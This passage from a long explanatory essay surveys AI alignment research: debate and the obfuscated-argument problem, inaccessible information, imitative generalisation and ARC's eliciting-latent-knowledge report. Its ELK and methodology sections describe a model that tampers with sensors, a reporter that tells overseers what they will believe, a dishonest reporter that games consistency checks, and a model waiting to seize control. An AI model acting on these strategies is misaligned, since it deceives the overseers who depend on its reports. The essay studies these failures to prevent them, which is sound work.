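The new rules did not help with arguments that were too big for either debater to understand. Barnes found one while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued that one jet would go farther, using the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. The rules at the time treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

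Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (December 2020). Both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is false and that a few bad steps must be responsible, but neither knows which ones.

Such an argument is simple to construct. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is wrong (the first if A is false, the second if A is true), and she does not need to know which. She can defend each claim with two more made in the same way, so that there are four claims and still only one mistake. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one of them is wrong.

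Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, one of which contains a mistake, and each step takes so much work to examine that the debaters can examine only ten. They have a 1 per cent chance of finding the mistake. Narrowing the argument down by halves, as in the prime number debate, does not help, because the honest debater has to guess which half contains the mistake every time. All ten guesses would be right in only about one debate in 1,000.

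A sound argument can also have 1,000 steps and need every one of them to be right. Its honest defender says that each step is very probably correct, while the dishonest opponent insists that there is a mistake somewhere but cannot say where. The judge hears the same two positions as in the debate about the flawed argument, but the honest and dishonest debaters have swapped sides. Ten checks find no mistake in the sound argument, and 99 times out of 100 they find none in the flawed one either. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or flawed, ten clean checks should raise her confidence that it is sound from 50 per cent to about 50.25 per cent.

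The judge could refuse to accept any argument this long, but then honest debaters would lose whenever the truth has no shorter defence. Long arguments are dangerous when they are also fragile, meaning that a few wrong steps can make them fail. If an argument instead fails only when at least 300 of its 1,000 steps are wrong, checking ten steps at random will expose a bad argument about 97 per cent of the time.

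Barnes and Christiano also gave a cryptographic example. RSA-2048 is a huge number that mathematicians can prove is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is so much harder than testing for primes. They found no similar explanation that would help the honest debater in the physics debates. Two of the honest arguments there reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

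### When the model's reasons are not human reasons

This result changed Christiano's judgement about whether honest argument wins by default. He and Barnes had hoped that debaters could unpack small parts of what they knew, so that a judge could trust an enormous argument after seeing a small part of it, but they now called this hope "overly optimistic". They wrote that, with limited computing power, debate can essentially be trusted only for conclusions that the honest debater has the resources to verify.

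Experts can know things that they can't easily justify to others, which makes debate difficult. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may rightly be 90 per cent sure of an answer because one approach feels clean and another messy, but she may have no argument that a layperson could check step by step. Models also learn from large numbers of examples, so much of what they know may be similarly hard to justify. In a debate, such a model has to replace its real reasons with an argument that people can follow, and it may be no better than its opponent at finding mistakes in such arguments.

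Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 that good arguments might depend on concepts the judge does not understand. Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with also raising the general problem of limited computing power. They added the observation that people could often construct arguments, in ordinary language and about ordinary physics, that neither side can check. They described this as a possible "important quantitative limitation" for both debate and amplification. In amplification, the equivalent is a set of subquestions that the model cannot answer.

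Barnes and Christiano did not conclude that debate was useless, and their evidence would not have supported that. A small group of people had run the debates, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. It was also unclear how often a model in training would discover the strategy. But even occasional failures matter if the aim is to learn everything a model knows, because they may be concentrated where the model knows things that people don't. Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could look either for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find mistakes, or for reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without an argument for each answer. Later work on debate mostly took the first approach, and Christiano's work at ARC took the second.

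### Writing the whole argument out

A reader of the 2020 post suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments before the debate, so that the honest one could quote the other's mistake. The reply was that this would work only for arguments short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved how much such rules can achieve.

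In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step, Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than the task itself requires, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. In the 1,000-step example, Bob would find the mistake by predicting what a person would say about each step.

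This requires that a person could check every step, and that the debaters are very good at predicting human judgements. An obfuscated argument fails because its author must also write out the difficult steps. But a true conclusion also fails if nobody can write out the model's reasoning in a form that people can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left that case as an open problem.

The proof also allows for disagreement among human raters. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and predicts that three-quarters of raters would find a serious flaw in one of them. If Bob challenges her, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters. Small errors in many such predictions can add up to a wrong conclusion, so the proof requires that if no single probability changes by more than ε, the probability of the final answer changes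 by less than *K* times ε. The number of human checks grows with the square of *K*. For an argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps to be right, *K* can be about 1,000 and its square about a million, so checking every step would take less work.

### Estimating instead of finding the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the opponent an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and her opponent Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. Alice now has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, whereas before Bob had to find one in her argument.

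Suppose Alice presents the flawed 1,000-step argument. Bob can reply that exactly one step is wrong and that it could be any of them, so each step is 99.9 per cent likely to be right. Alice does not know where the mistake is either, so she cannot find a step where Bob's figure is noticeably off, and she gains nothing from the obfuscation.

But Bob can give the same reply to the sound argument. Each of his figures is then too low by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little for Alice to exploit, yet his view of the conclusion is completely wrong. An honest Alice therefore has to find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence can be stable if it survives the loss of a few of them.

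If Alice has a stable argument and can settle its subclaims, she can always win honestly. If she is dishonest, an honest Bob can win on average with a similar amount of computing power, whether or not her argument is stable. The protocol is therefore designed to reject some true claims in order to avoid accepting false ones. Many true claims may have no stable argument, or none that a model can find. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how the researchers had defined stability. Three of the six authors found and corrected the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

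Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the 2020 finding more strongly than Barnes and Christiano had. Obfuscation had arisen naturally in the human debates, which they took as a sign that it is "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning that training may tend to lead there. But their results fit Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that debate could be trusted for arguments that are small or robust. The 2023 protocol handles arguments small enough to write out in full, and the 2025 protocol handles robust ones. Neither covers a long and fragile argument for something the model knows by other means.

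*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument depends on a protocol with a similar stability condition and assumes good human input. Other theorists are trying to do without an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single model has to prove its answer to a judge.

### Experiments with language models

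Language models can now act as the debaters, with better results than the early physics debates. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with a baseline of 60 per cent. The wiki also reports that when weak language models judged stronger ones, debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer without an opponent.

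A gain of 28 percentage points is large, and it is good evidence that debate can help a judge who knows less than the debaters. The judges' accuracy was still slightly below the 90 per cent that OpenAI's team had wanted, although the tasks were different. Average accuracy is also weak evidence about obfuscated arguments, because a judge can do well on most questions while consistently getting the wrong answer on the few where the strategy works. A debater that has not trained hard to win may never try the strategy at all. Researchers have mostly run these experiments on standard datasets with known answers. Many of those answers probably have short arguments in their favour, and even on the cautious view of 2020, the honest debater should do well on such questions.

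## Why ARC chose to plan for the worst case

The debate experiments ran into trouble when a debater knew something for reasons that nobody could lay out as an argument. Christiano (2020) had described a more general difficulty in *Inaccessible Information*, six months before he and Barnes published the obfuscated argument problem. He considered a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. People can train the model by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict well, it may need a detailed picture of what she is thinking. But people cannot check claims about her thoughts, so they cannot train the model to report them correctly.

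### Knowledge that training does not bring out

Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check also reports it correctly. For example, a model trained to forecast the next day might also be right about the next month. All other information is inaccessible. People can read a bank statement, but it may be much harder to find out who really controls the account. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. Someone there could train a network on a few hundred days of observations and predict the planets' positions accurately without having a theory of why they move.

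The obvious remedy, asking the model questions and rewarding plausible and consistent answers, could produce either of two policies. One is to answer honestly, according to the model's own picture of the world. The other is to give whichever answer will most please the trainer. If Alice looks happy but is miserable, the honest policy answers that she is miserable and the other answers that she is happy. The two agree wherever the trainer knows the answer. Elsewhere the second policy gets at least as much reward, and it gets more whenever the truth looks wrong to the trainer. It may also be simpler, since a capable model can already predict people's reactions, whereas honesty requires extra machinery to translate the model's knowledge into words. Christiano returned to this problem in several posts between May and July 2021, contrasting answering questions honestly with predicting human answers.

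Splitting up the question does not solve the problem either. Suppose a network has learned how the world works from an enormous number of videos, and it predicts that a certain computer will fail. The full justification for this prediction lies in the training process, whose intermediate results are too numerous for the network to store and would take too much computation to work out again. Neither amplification nor debate can recover this justification.

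Christiano thought this mattered because of competition. He imagined a company that managed itself entirely by numbers it could easily test. It would let its code decay and use up its customers' goodwill, because the tests measure neither. People who can use only accessible information would be at a similar disadvantage against an AI that uses everything it knows. To compete safely, they need to know specifically whether a plan will leave them in a good position, whereas an AI becomes dangerous if it can measure progress towards any long-term goal.

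In a June 2020 post, Christiano wrote that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be a complete solution, though he still considered amplification the best concrete strategy. He also told a reader that he had not become more pessimistic. Both can be true because, by his later account, he had changed his mind about two years before the post. Until mid-2017 he had thought something like amplification might work without many big changes, but by early 2018 he believed it needed fundamental additions.

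### Judging hypotheses instead of answers

Christiano's proposed addition was called "learning the prior". Barnes, who worked with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021), using photographs of dogs. In a labelled set, all the huskies are on snow, but in a second, unlabelled set, some are on grass. A network may learn from the first set that a dog with many white pixels below it is a husky. This rule fits all the labelled photographs but fails for huskies on grass. People would find it silly and prefer a rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Imitative generalisation uses their judgement to choose between such rules.

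Let *z* be a set of instructions for telling breeds apart. People judge how plausible different versions of *z* are, and how likely each label in the first set would be if *z* were right. In practice they would compare pairs, because few people can state such probabilities directly. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, so that a computer can search through far more versions than people could read. It looks for the version with the highest score:

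$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

*D* is the labelled set, *x* a photograph, *y* its label, and *P*<sub>H</sub> the probability that people assign. The snow rule and the wolf rule fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the sum is the same for both. If people find the wolf rule 100 times more plausible to begin with, its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. People then use the higher-scoring instructions to label a sample of the second set, and a final model learns to imitate them and labels the rest. Because this model only handles photographs of the kind it was trained on, people rather than the network decide how to extend the rule from snow to grass.

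The instructions would also help with inaccessible information, because they would contain the lessons of the data in a form people can use. Without them, an amplified person might have to go back through the whole dataset for every question that depends on those lessons.

It is hard to decide what *z* should consist of. A text that contained everything a vision model knows would be extremely long, and good texts are hard to search for because there is no simple way to calculate which small change would improve one. Some knowledge may not fit into words at all. A blind person could in theory label the photographs by following written instructions about every pixel, but they would be absurdly long. Barnes thought people might be in a similar position with instructions about how proteins fold.

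She also considered making *z* a neural network with notes on what its parts do. The blind person could then rely on the parts that detect ears, tails and fluffy coats. But the notes could be wrong, since a note that calls the snow detector a husky detector fits the labelled photographs just as well as a correct one. Someone might notice that ears and tails have no effect on this "husky detector" and reject the note as implausible, but Barnes did not know what kind of notes would let people do this for everything a network has learned. She called the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

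### Setting sudden disasters aside

Christiano also looked for an easier version of the problem to solve first. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), he called a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Developers can then collect new data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens, so they care only about its average behaviour over a long time. If circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it. The main remaining task is finding the right thing to reward.

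He gave this a mathematical form. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can matter, *k* the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions, and *T* the total number of decisions. The system should do worse than an aligned one by no more than some constant times

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

If *k* and the constant are both 1, the total loss over 10,000 decisions is at most 100ρ, or 1 per cent of ρ per decision on average. Over a million decisions, the limit on the average falls to 0.1 per cent of ρ. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this type for a simple class of training problems that does not include neural networks. Christiano expected something similar to hold for neural networks, as long as training can find the aligned model easily enough.

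This version excludes a deceptively aligned model that waits for a single opportunity to seize control. Christiano considered such catastrophes the other half of the alignment problem and thought they were harder to define. He hoped that a way to find out what a model knows would help with both halves, because a model planning to seize control knows, in some sense, about the plan.

Low-stakes decisions can still add up to a disaster if society deteriorates in thousands of small steps that nobody understands. A later commenter argued that existing techniques mostly solved the low-stakes problem. That would be true only if people, with whatever help they have, can tell which steps are bad, and inaccessible information is a reason to doubt that they can.

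### One cycle of the method

*My research methodology* (March 2021) describes how Christiano worked. He wanted to avoid "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He would propose a training method, then try to tell a plausible story in which the method produced such an AI or could not compete with unaligned systems. If he found one, he revised the method or looked for a new one, even if he thought the story might never happen. His work on imitative generalisation is an example of this process.

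The starting point is an AI that watches the world through cameras and predicts the footage each possible plan would produce. People then rate the predicted videos. In the first failure story, the AI chooses a plan that secretly tampers with the cameras, so the videos look wonderful whatever is really happening. Amplification might help people notice the tampering, but it fails if the crucial events take place off-screen and the AI's reasons for expecting them cannot be split into parts. The next proposal, imitative generalisation, searches for a description of the world that people find plausible and can use to predict the footage. The hope is that the description will also show whether someone is tampering with the cameras.

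To break this method, Christiano imagined an AI that models the world as a huge collection of atoms. It predicts the footage by reading it off the atoms in the computer that stores it. A description that lets people make the same predictions has to include all these atoms, but it does not have to say which of them make up a person or a hacked camera. Adding those facts makes the description less plausible in advance without improving the predictions. If people gave the extra facts a probability of one in 1,000, the score in the formula above would fall by about 6.9. The search would therefore drop the facts that people need.

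Christiano then found a contradiction in the story. No computer can run a complete atom-by-atom simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But the story was easy to repair. The AI could reason in less detail and still use concepts unfamiliar to people, and the drawbacks of including the useful facts would still outweigh the benefits. He thought this version could probably happen, so he went back to improving or replacing imitative generalisation.

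He did all this without running an experiment. The work could succeed in two ways. He might find a precise method for which nobody could tell a failure story, and developers would then build it and see how it worked. Or he might combine the failure stories into a general explanation of why alignment could be impossible, which would at least show what the hard part is.

In practice he applied the method less strictly than this suggests. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that people had raised a similar objection to amplification years earlier, when they asked how people who each know only one language could translate between two. Christiano replied that he treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, and that there had probably always been such stories for amplification. He had kept working on it anyway, partly because he saw no sharp line between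 changing a method and replacing it.

### How good is the argument for it?

The first advantage Christiano claimed is speed, because it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. This helps researchers reject bad proposals quickly, but not confirm good ones. A reader objected that a solution has to handle every plausible story of failure, including those nobody has thought of. Christiano expected at best some convincing arguments and several years in which people tried to find such a story and could not, rather than a proof of safety. A method that passed this test might still have a flaw that a small group of researchers had missed.

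The computer engineer Wei Dai thought the history of cryptography gave reason for pessimism here. Christiano answered that when a supposedly secure system fails, a theorist could usually have described the attack in advance, and that its builders did not care enough about security. He added that examples of analyses failing in subtle, surprising ways might make him more pessimistic.

The second advantage is that developers would not have to rely on neural networks happening to turn out well. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in spring 2021, Christiano said that alignment researchers disagreed about three questions: whether models would learn to look good or to do what people wanted, how alien the models' knowledge would be, and how much time people would have to adapt. Nobody could answer these questions with confidence, so a method that worked whatever the answers were would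 be very valuable.

But such a method may not exist. Christiano gave himself a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding one that at least seemed to work, and he said that most people around him were much less hopeful. He admitted that his estimate came largely from a "soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that his understanding had improved greatly over ten years. Another was that egregious misalignment is such a strange failure that people who knew what they were doing should be able to prevent it. He compared it to a program that opens a compressed file and ends up sending the user's keystrokes to a stranger, which careful programmers should be able to rule out whatever the facts about compression.

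Several readers disagreed. One wrote that optimising hard for almost any goal leads to misalignment by default, and that nobody could yet describe, in enough detail to write the code, a system that avoids it. Another replied that most possible bridges would also fall down, but the ones people build usually stay up. The first reader made the good point in response that engineers can at least sketch a bridge that would stand. Preventing misalignment may well be possible in principle, as Christiano thought, but knowing that doesn't help much in estimating how long it will take to learn how.

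The third advantage is that researchers can start before powerful models exist, using simple imaginary cases. Christiano accepted that real networks would not learn to simulate physics atom by atom. But he argued that a method that fails on a model with simple thinking is unlikely to work on one with complex thinking, since he knew of no proposal that works because of complexity. That is a fair reason to test proposals on simple cases first. One reader was more worried about methods that work on toy cases but fail in practice. Christiano said that if that happened, he would move on to more complex cases.

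However, Christiano's procedure deliberately leaves out how likely the failures are. A developer may have to choose between an expensive method that survives every story and a cheap one that fails only in a strange case, and choosing sensibly requires knowing roughly how probable that case is.

Experiments may also turn out to be more useful than theory. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even a method that looked good on paper would need measurements, because it could make a system 1.01 times as expensive or 101 times. He expected practical work to eventually need far more investment than theory, and recommended doing both at once. He was therefore arguing only that some people should work on the worst-case method.

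*Can we safely automate alignment research* gives another argument for experiments. If AI systems do much of the research, people must be able to judge their work, which is easier when they can check it with experiments or formal methods. Deciding whether a failure story is plausible usually involves neither, so this part of Christiano's method may be difficult to hand over to AI.

Christiano was not relying on the method to prevent a catastrophe. He told a critic that most of his optimism came from thinking that improvised safety measures would probably work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely. He hoped new alignment techniques would reduce the total risk by perhaps 25 to 50 per cent.

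### Would anyone wait for the answer?

This kind of research only helps if it finishes in time and developers use the results. Christiano discussed this in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, and they published the exchange in February 2023. Alfour thought competition would leave alignment with 1 to 5 per cent of total investment. Christiano predicted 5 to 50 per cent, depending on how serious the risks looked. If they looked significant but somewhat subtle, he expected concern about them to delay AI by three to six months. In the median scenario among those that end badly, he expected a delay of one to two years.

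Alfour's more important objection was that even with plenty of money and time, alignment researchers would find it hard to make progress because they get so little feedback on their work. Failure stories are a partial answer, since they provide quick feedback without an experiment. But they mostly show that a proposal is bad, and rejecting many proposals does not necessarily bring researchers closer to a good one. Even on Christiano's figures, a delay of a year or two would be short compared with the ten years he had already spent thinking about the problem.

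### Leaving OpenAI

Christiano said in the 2021 question-and-answer session that he left OpenAI mainly to work on theoretical questions. He had always expected to return to them, and he thought OpenAI was not the best place for them. He said he would probably have left earlier if Geoffrey Irving's departure had not put him in charge of the alignment team. Many of the colleagues he talked to had also left, so he had less reason to stay. The departures had already caused a reorganisation, so it seemed to him a good time to change his team's management, though he admitted this might be a rationalisation.

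Christiano wrote under *My research methodology* that he had paused his theoretical work to help get applied work started, and that his return to theory did not come from a new belief that the algorithms weren't ready. He did not say that he left OpenAI in protest or because of the problems with debate. He said his new project grew out of a clear picture of amplification's limits, so by his own account those limits influenced what he worked on next, but not his decision to leave. He agreed that it was not a complete coincidence that others left at around the same time, but was reluctant to speak for them. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied alignment work.

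He thought such work was important partly because people might fail at alignment through poor execution, even if the problem was not especially hard. ARC aimed to supply what applied teams lacked. Its first goal was to find a method, or at least ideas for one, that AI companies could adopt immediately and that would leave them much better prepared for later systems. Christiano planned to publish the results, advise the companies, and help people choose what to ask for when they put pressure on the companies. Even if no company adopted the method, he thought alignment researchers would be better off with a proposal they could all support.

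Christiano hoped to hire about two researchers in 2021 and, if things went fairly well, to double ARC's size every one to two years for a while. The theory team has grown much more slowly. In December 2021 ARC published its first technical report, on eliciting latent knowledge, which ARC called "central to alignment". Amplification, debate and imitative generalisation had all left that problem open.

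## Eliciting latent knowledge: the problem and the proposals that failed

In ARC's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made Christiano's story about an AI that tampers with cameras precise enough for other people to work on. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and the other two at ARC. The three asked how to train a model to report facts that it relies on for its predictions but that people cannot see. They went through about ten answers and found a way for each to fail.

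### A diamond in a vault

Their example is a high-security building that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera, but she leaves the building's machinery to an AI because there is far more of it than she knows how to operate. The core of the AI is a neural network called the predictor. It takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts the video that would follow. People rate these forecasts, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast gets the best rating from that model.

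The search may pick a plan that tampers with the camera, as in Christiano's earlier story, or one that replaces the diamond with a fake, because the forecast video looks just as good. The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues thought this was sensible but did not want to rely on it, because a sufficiently clever plan could fool every sensor. It could even incapacitate a human inspector and forge the report. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers having an AI design new sensors and experiments. In the worst case, these come too late because the tampering has already cut the owner's equipment off from the world and connected it to a convincing simulation.

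The predictor itself is a better source of information. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, it must somehow have accounted for the tampering. In this sense it has latent knowledge of the tampering, and the owner only needs a truthful answer to the question "Is the diamond still there?"

ARC had no formal definition of knowledge. It counted a wrong answer as a failure only if the model understood the question, the answer was clearly wrong, and the model was using the true facts to make its forecast. These conditions leave room for dispute, but a model meets all of them if it forecasts a fake diamond and then answers that no one has taken the real one.

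### Two reporters with the same score

To get answers, the owner adds a second part to the network, called the reporter. It receives a question *q* and the predictor's internal state *z*, which contains whatever the predictor has worked out about the situation. It then returns an answer *R*(*q*, *z*). People train it on situations that are simple enough for them to be sure what happened. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

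$$L(R) = \text{average of } \ell_H\big(q, R(q,z)\big) + \lambda\, C(R)$$

The first term is the loss that people assign to the answers. For example, an answer might have a loss of 1 if it is clearly worse than an alternative and 0 otherwise. The second term is an optional penalty on the reporter itself, such as on its size, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The simplest method is to leave out the penalty and hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly.

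That might work, but at least two reporters fit the training data, and they resemble the two policies Christiano described in 2020. The direct translator outputs what the predictor represents as true. The human simulator outputs what it predicts a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions. Suppose the training data consist of 1,000 situations, all labeled correctly.

| Situation | Cases in training | Correct answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
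|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in full view | 100 | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a perfect fake picture | 0 | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters have a loss of zero, and another million cases like the first two rows would not change that. Correctly labelled cases like the third would distinguish them, but the people labelling the data would get those cases wrong. Asking the reporter whether it is honest does not help either. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of a model that says whatever people are most likely to believe, and therefore answers yes.

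If the data includes five hidden thefts that people label "yes", the human simulator still has a loss of zero, while the direct translator's rises to 0.005, so training selects the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside because they saw several ways to reduce such errors, including rechecking the few labels that most affect the outcome. They thought that enough care might bring the rate down to even one error in a billion, which seems optimistic for human judgements. But they had good reason to start with perfect labels, since the simplest method can fail even with those.

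### Two models of the same world

The report describes both the predictor and the human as Bayesian networks in order to define exactly what the two reporters do. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, together with the probability of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. Someone who observes a few of the variables can calculate how likely the possible values of the others are.

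Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone steals the diamond and, independently, a 1 per cent chance that someone rigs the camera to show it. She will see a diamond if it is there (90 per cent) or if it is gone and the camera is rigged (0.1 per cent). When she sees one, she should be about 99.9 per cent sure that it is there. But the predictor's network may represent a fault in the camera's memory that she has never heard of, which may make it almost certain that the camera is showing a recording.

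The human simulator takes the video and the actions from the predictor, repeats the owner's calculation and answers that the diamond is in the vault. The direct translator uses the predictor's other variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the owner has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a thief's bag". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of the owner's values includes that point.

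This translation is easy because both networks contain diamonds. But an AI might describe the world with quite different concepts from ours, and ARC called finding a map between the two models the core difficulty. This problem is known as ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of concepts used to describe the world. Researchers at MIRI had worked on it for years, and ARC credited them.

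An AI might reason about atoms where people reason about solid objects, or forecast social trends without considering what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues were most worried that an AI's reasoning might be so messy that people would not recognise its parts as concepts.

No real neural network or person reasons by calculating probabilities in one large Bayesian network. Like Christiano's earlier imaginary cases, the example is useful because a good training method should not fail on a simple predictor. ARC expected messier predictors to make honesty harder to train, if anything.

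### Giving people better information

The first group of proposals is meant to produce labels that the human simulator would get wrong. One person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label the results herself. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses one, while an observer thinks of three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, and the direct translator gives the right one.

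However, the operator's trick uses only things people can understand. A more thorough human simulator could check for all 100 weaknesses and match every label, but it would still miss an attack that relies on a property of transistors that nobody knows about.

People could learn about transistors with help from AI, which amplification and debate were designed to provide. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that both methods worked perfectly and produced assistants that honestly explained everything they found. They thought ELK might remain unsolved even then, because training a network can be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process people can follow. A model that explains why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than one that only predicts its shape.

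The amount of computing matters because ARC wanted a method that needs only slightly more than training an unaligned system does. Within that limit, the assistants may be unable to teach people everything the predictor has learned. The reporter can then imitate people at their best-informed and still fail to report tampering that those people do not understand. This counterexample would be weaker if developers were willing to accept a much higher alignment tax.

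Imitative generalisation was meant to close the gap by searching directly for the model of the world that lets people make the best predictions. The best model may have no variable for a diamond, just as Christiano's earlier atom-by-atom description did not specify which atoms made up a person. People could use such a model to predict the video perfectly without knowing how to label anything else.

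The report compares this to receiving the source code of the universe from aliens. If people had time to study the code while it ran, they might discover, perhaps within a few years, which parts correspond to tables and people, and the right match might then seem obvious. But ARC wanted to know how people would recognise the right match for any model they might receive. That question is much the same as the original one, so better labels left the problem unsolved.

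### Penalising the wrong reporter

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center concluded from this that better data alone would probably not be enough. The training method would also have to account for how the reporter works, with a penalty like the second term in the formula.

A penalty on complexity favors the direct translator over the human simulator only if the predictor is simple enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. Suppose the human model takes a million parameters and the penalty is 0.1 per million, so the simulator's penalty is 0.1. If the predictor is simple, a translator might need 200,000 parameters, for a penalty of 0.02. If the predictor is vast and strange, the translator might need 50 million, for a penalty of 5.

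| Predictor | Penalty on the direct translator | Penalty on the human simulator | Training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.02 | 0.10 | Direct translator |
| Vast and strange | 5.00 | 0.10 | Human simulator |

Both reporters have zero loss on the labels, so their total losses differ only in the penalty. Changing λ multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it never changes which is smaller.

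Christiano and colleagues illustrated the second row with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that become live or dead according to fixed rules. Some patterns of cells behave like objects, such as a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Suppose the predictor keeps track of every cell, while the inhabitants of this world see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects. The translator has to store the exact pattern of every object, so doubling the number of cells in an object doubles what it has to store. The simulator stores only how objects behave, so its storage grows more slowly with their size. For large enough objects, the simulator is simpler than the translator.

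A penalty on computing time faces a similar problem. If the predictor has ten trillion variables, finding the answer among them may take longer than imitating a person. But the translator can use reasoning the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to work everything out again from the video. If the questions are hard enough, answering honestly might take less computing time. Nobody knew how to produce such questions reliably. An encrypted message, for example, is hard for the simulator to read, but the predictor probably can't read it either. Christiano and colleagues regarded this counterexample as less decisive than the earlier ones.

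They also considered penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, whereas the translator can use earlier steps. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can already determine that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. The penalty therefore favours a reporter that answers "safe" at this point and ignores any later theft.

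Another difference is that a translator works only with the predictor it was made for, while the simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. ARC therefore considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. A dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and outputting nonsense if it is not. To make this check, it would have to store a description of the predictor, which would make the reporter more complex. But that description may be short if the predictor applies a few physical laws to an enormous number of atoms.

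### Catching a reporter in a contradiction

People might also catch a dishonest reporter by comparing its answers in many situations. Christiano and colleagues gave a numerical example. Suppose that repeatedly reading one part of the computer's memory seems harmless but actually helps to corrupt the camera. When the vault does this, the predictor assigns a probability of 49 per cent to tampering and 1 per cent to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond appears safe in about half of the cases. People do not know what the memory trick does, so they consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, at 1 per cent each.

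The human simulator has to explain why the diamond appears safe so often. It attributes half of those cases to tampering and half to the diamond being safe, so it reports each in 25 per cent of all cases. It almost never reports both together, although independent reports would coincide in about 6 per cent of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases and a safe diamond in 1 per cent, and the two coincide about as often as chance would suggest. People could therefore look for the human simulator's unnatural either-or pattern and penalise it.

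A dishonest reporter could respond by predicting which checks people will make and adjusting its answers to pass them. It would need to find where people's expectations go wrong, but it might not need the whole predictor to do so. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, a model only twice the size of the human one might be enough to find the errors, and running it many times would still take relatively little compute. Christiano and colleagues admitted that this argument was "very far from watertight".

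ARC's researchers were most excited by the idea of examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's model of the world is, while the simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that people will accept. A training method that could distinguish these reasons might be able to select the translator, but the researchers could not define a reason precisely enough to build such a method.

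### The prize

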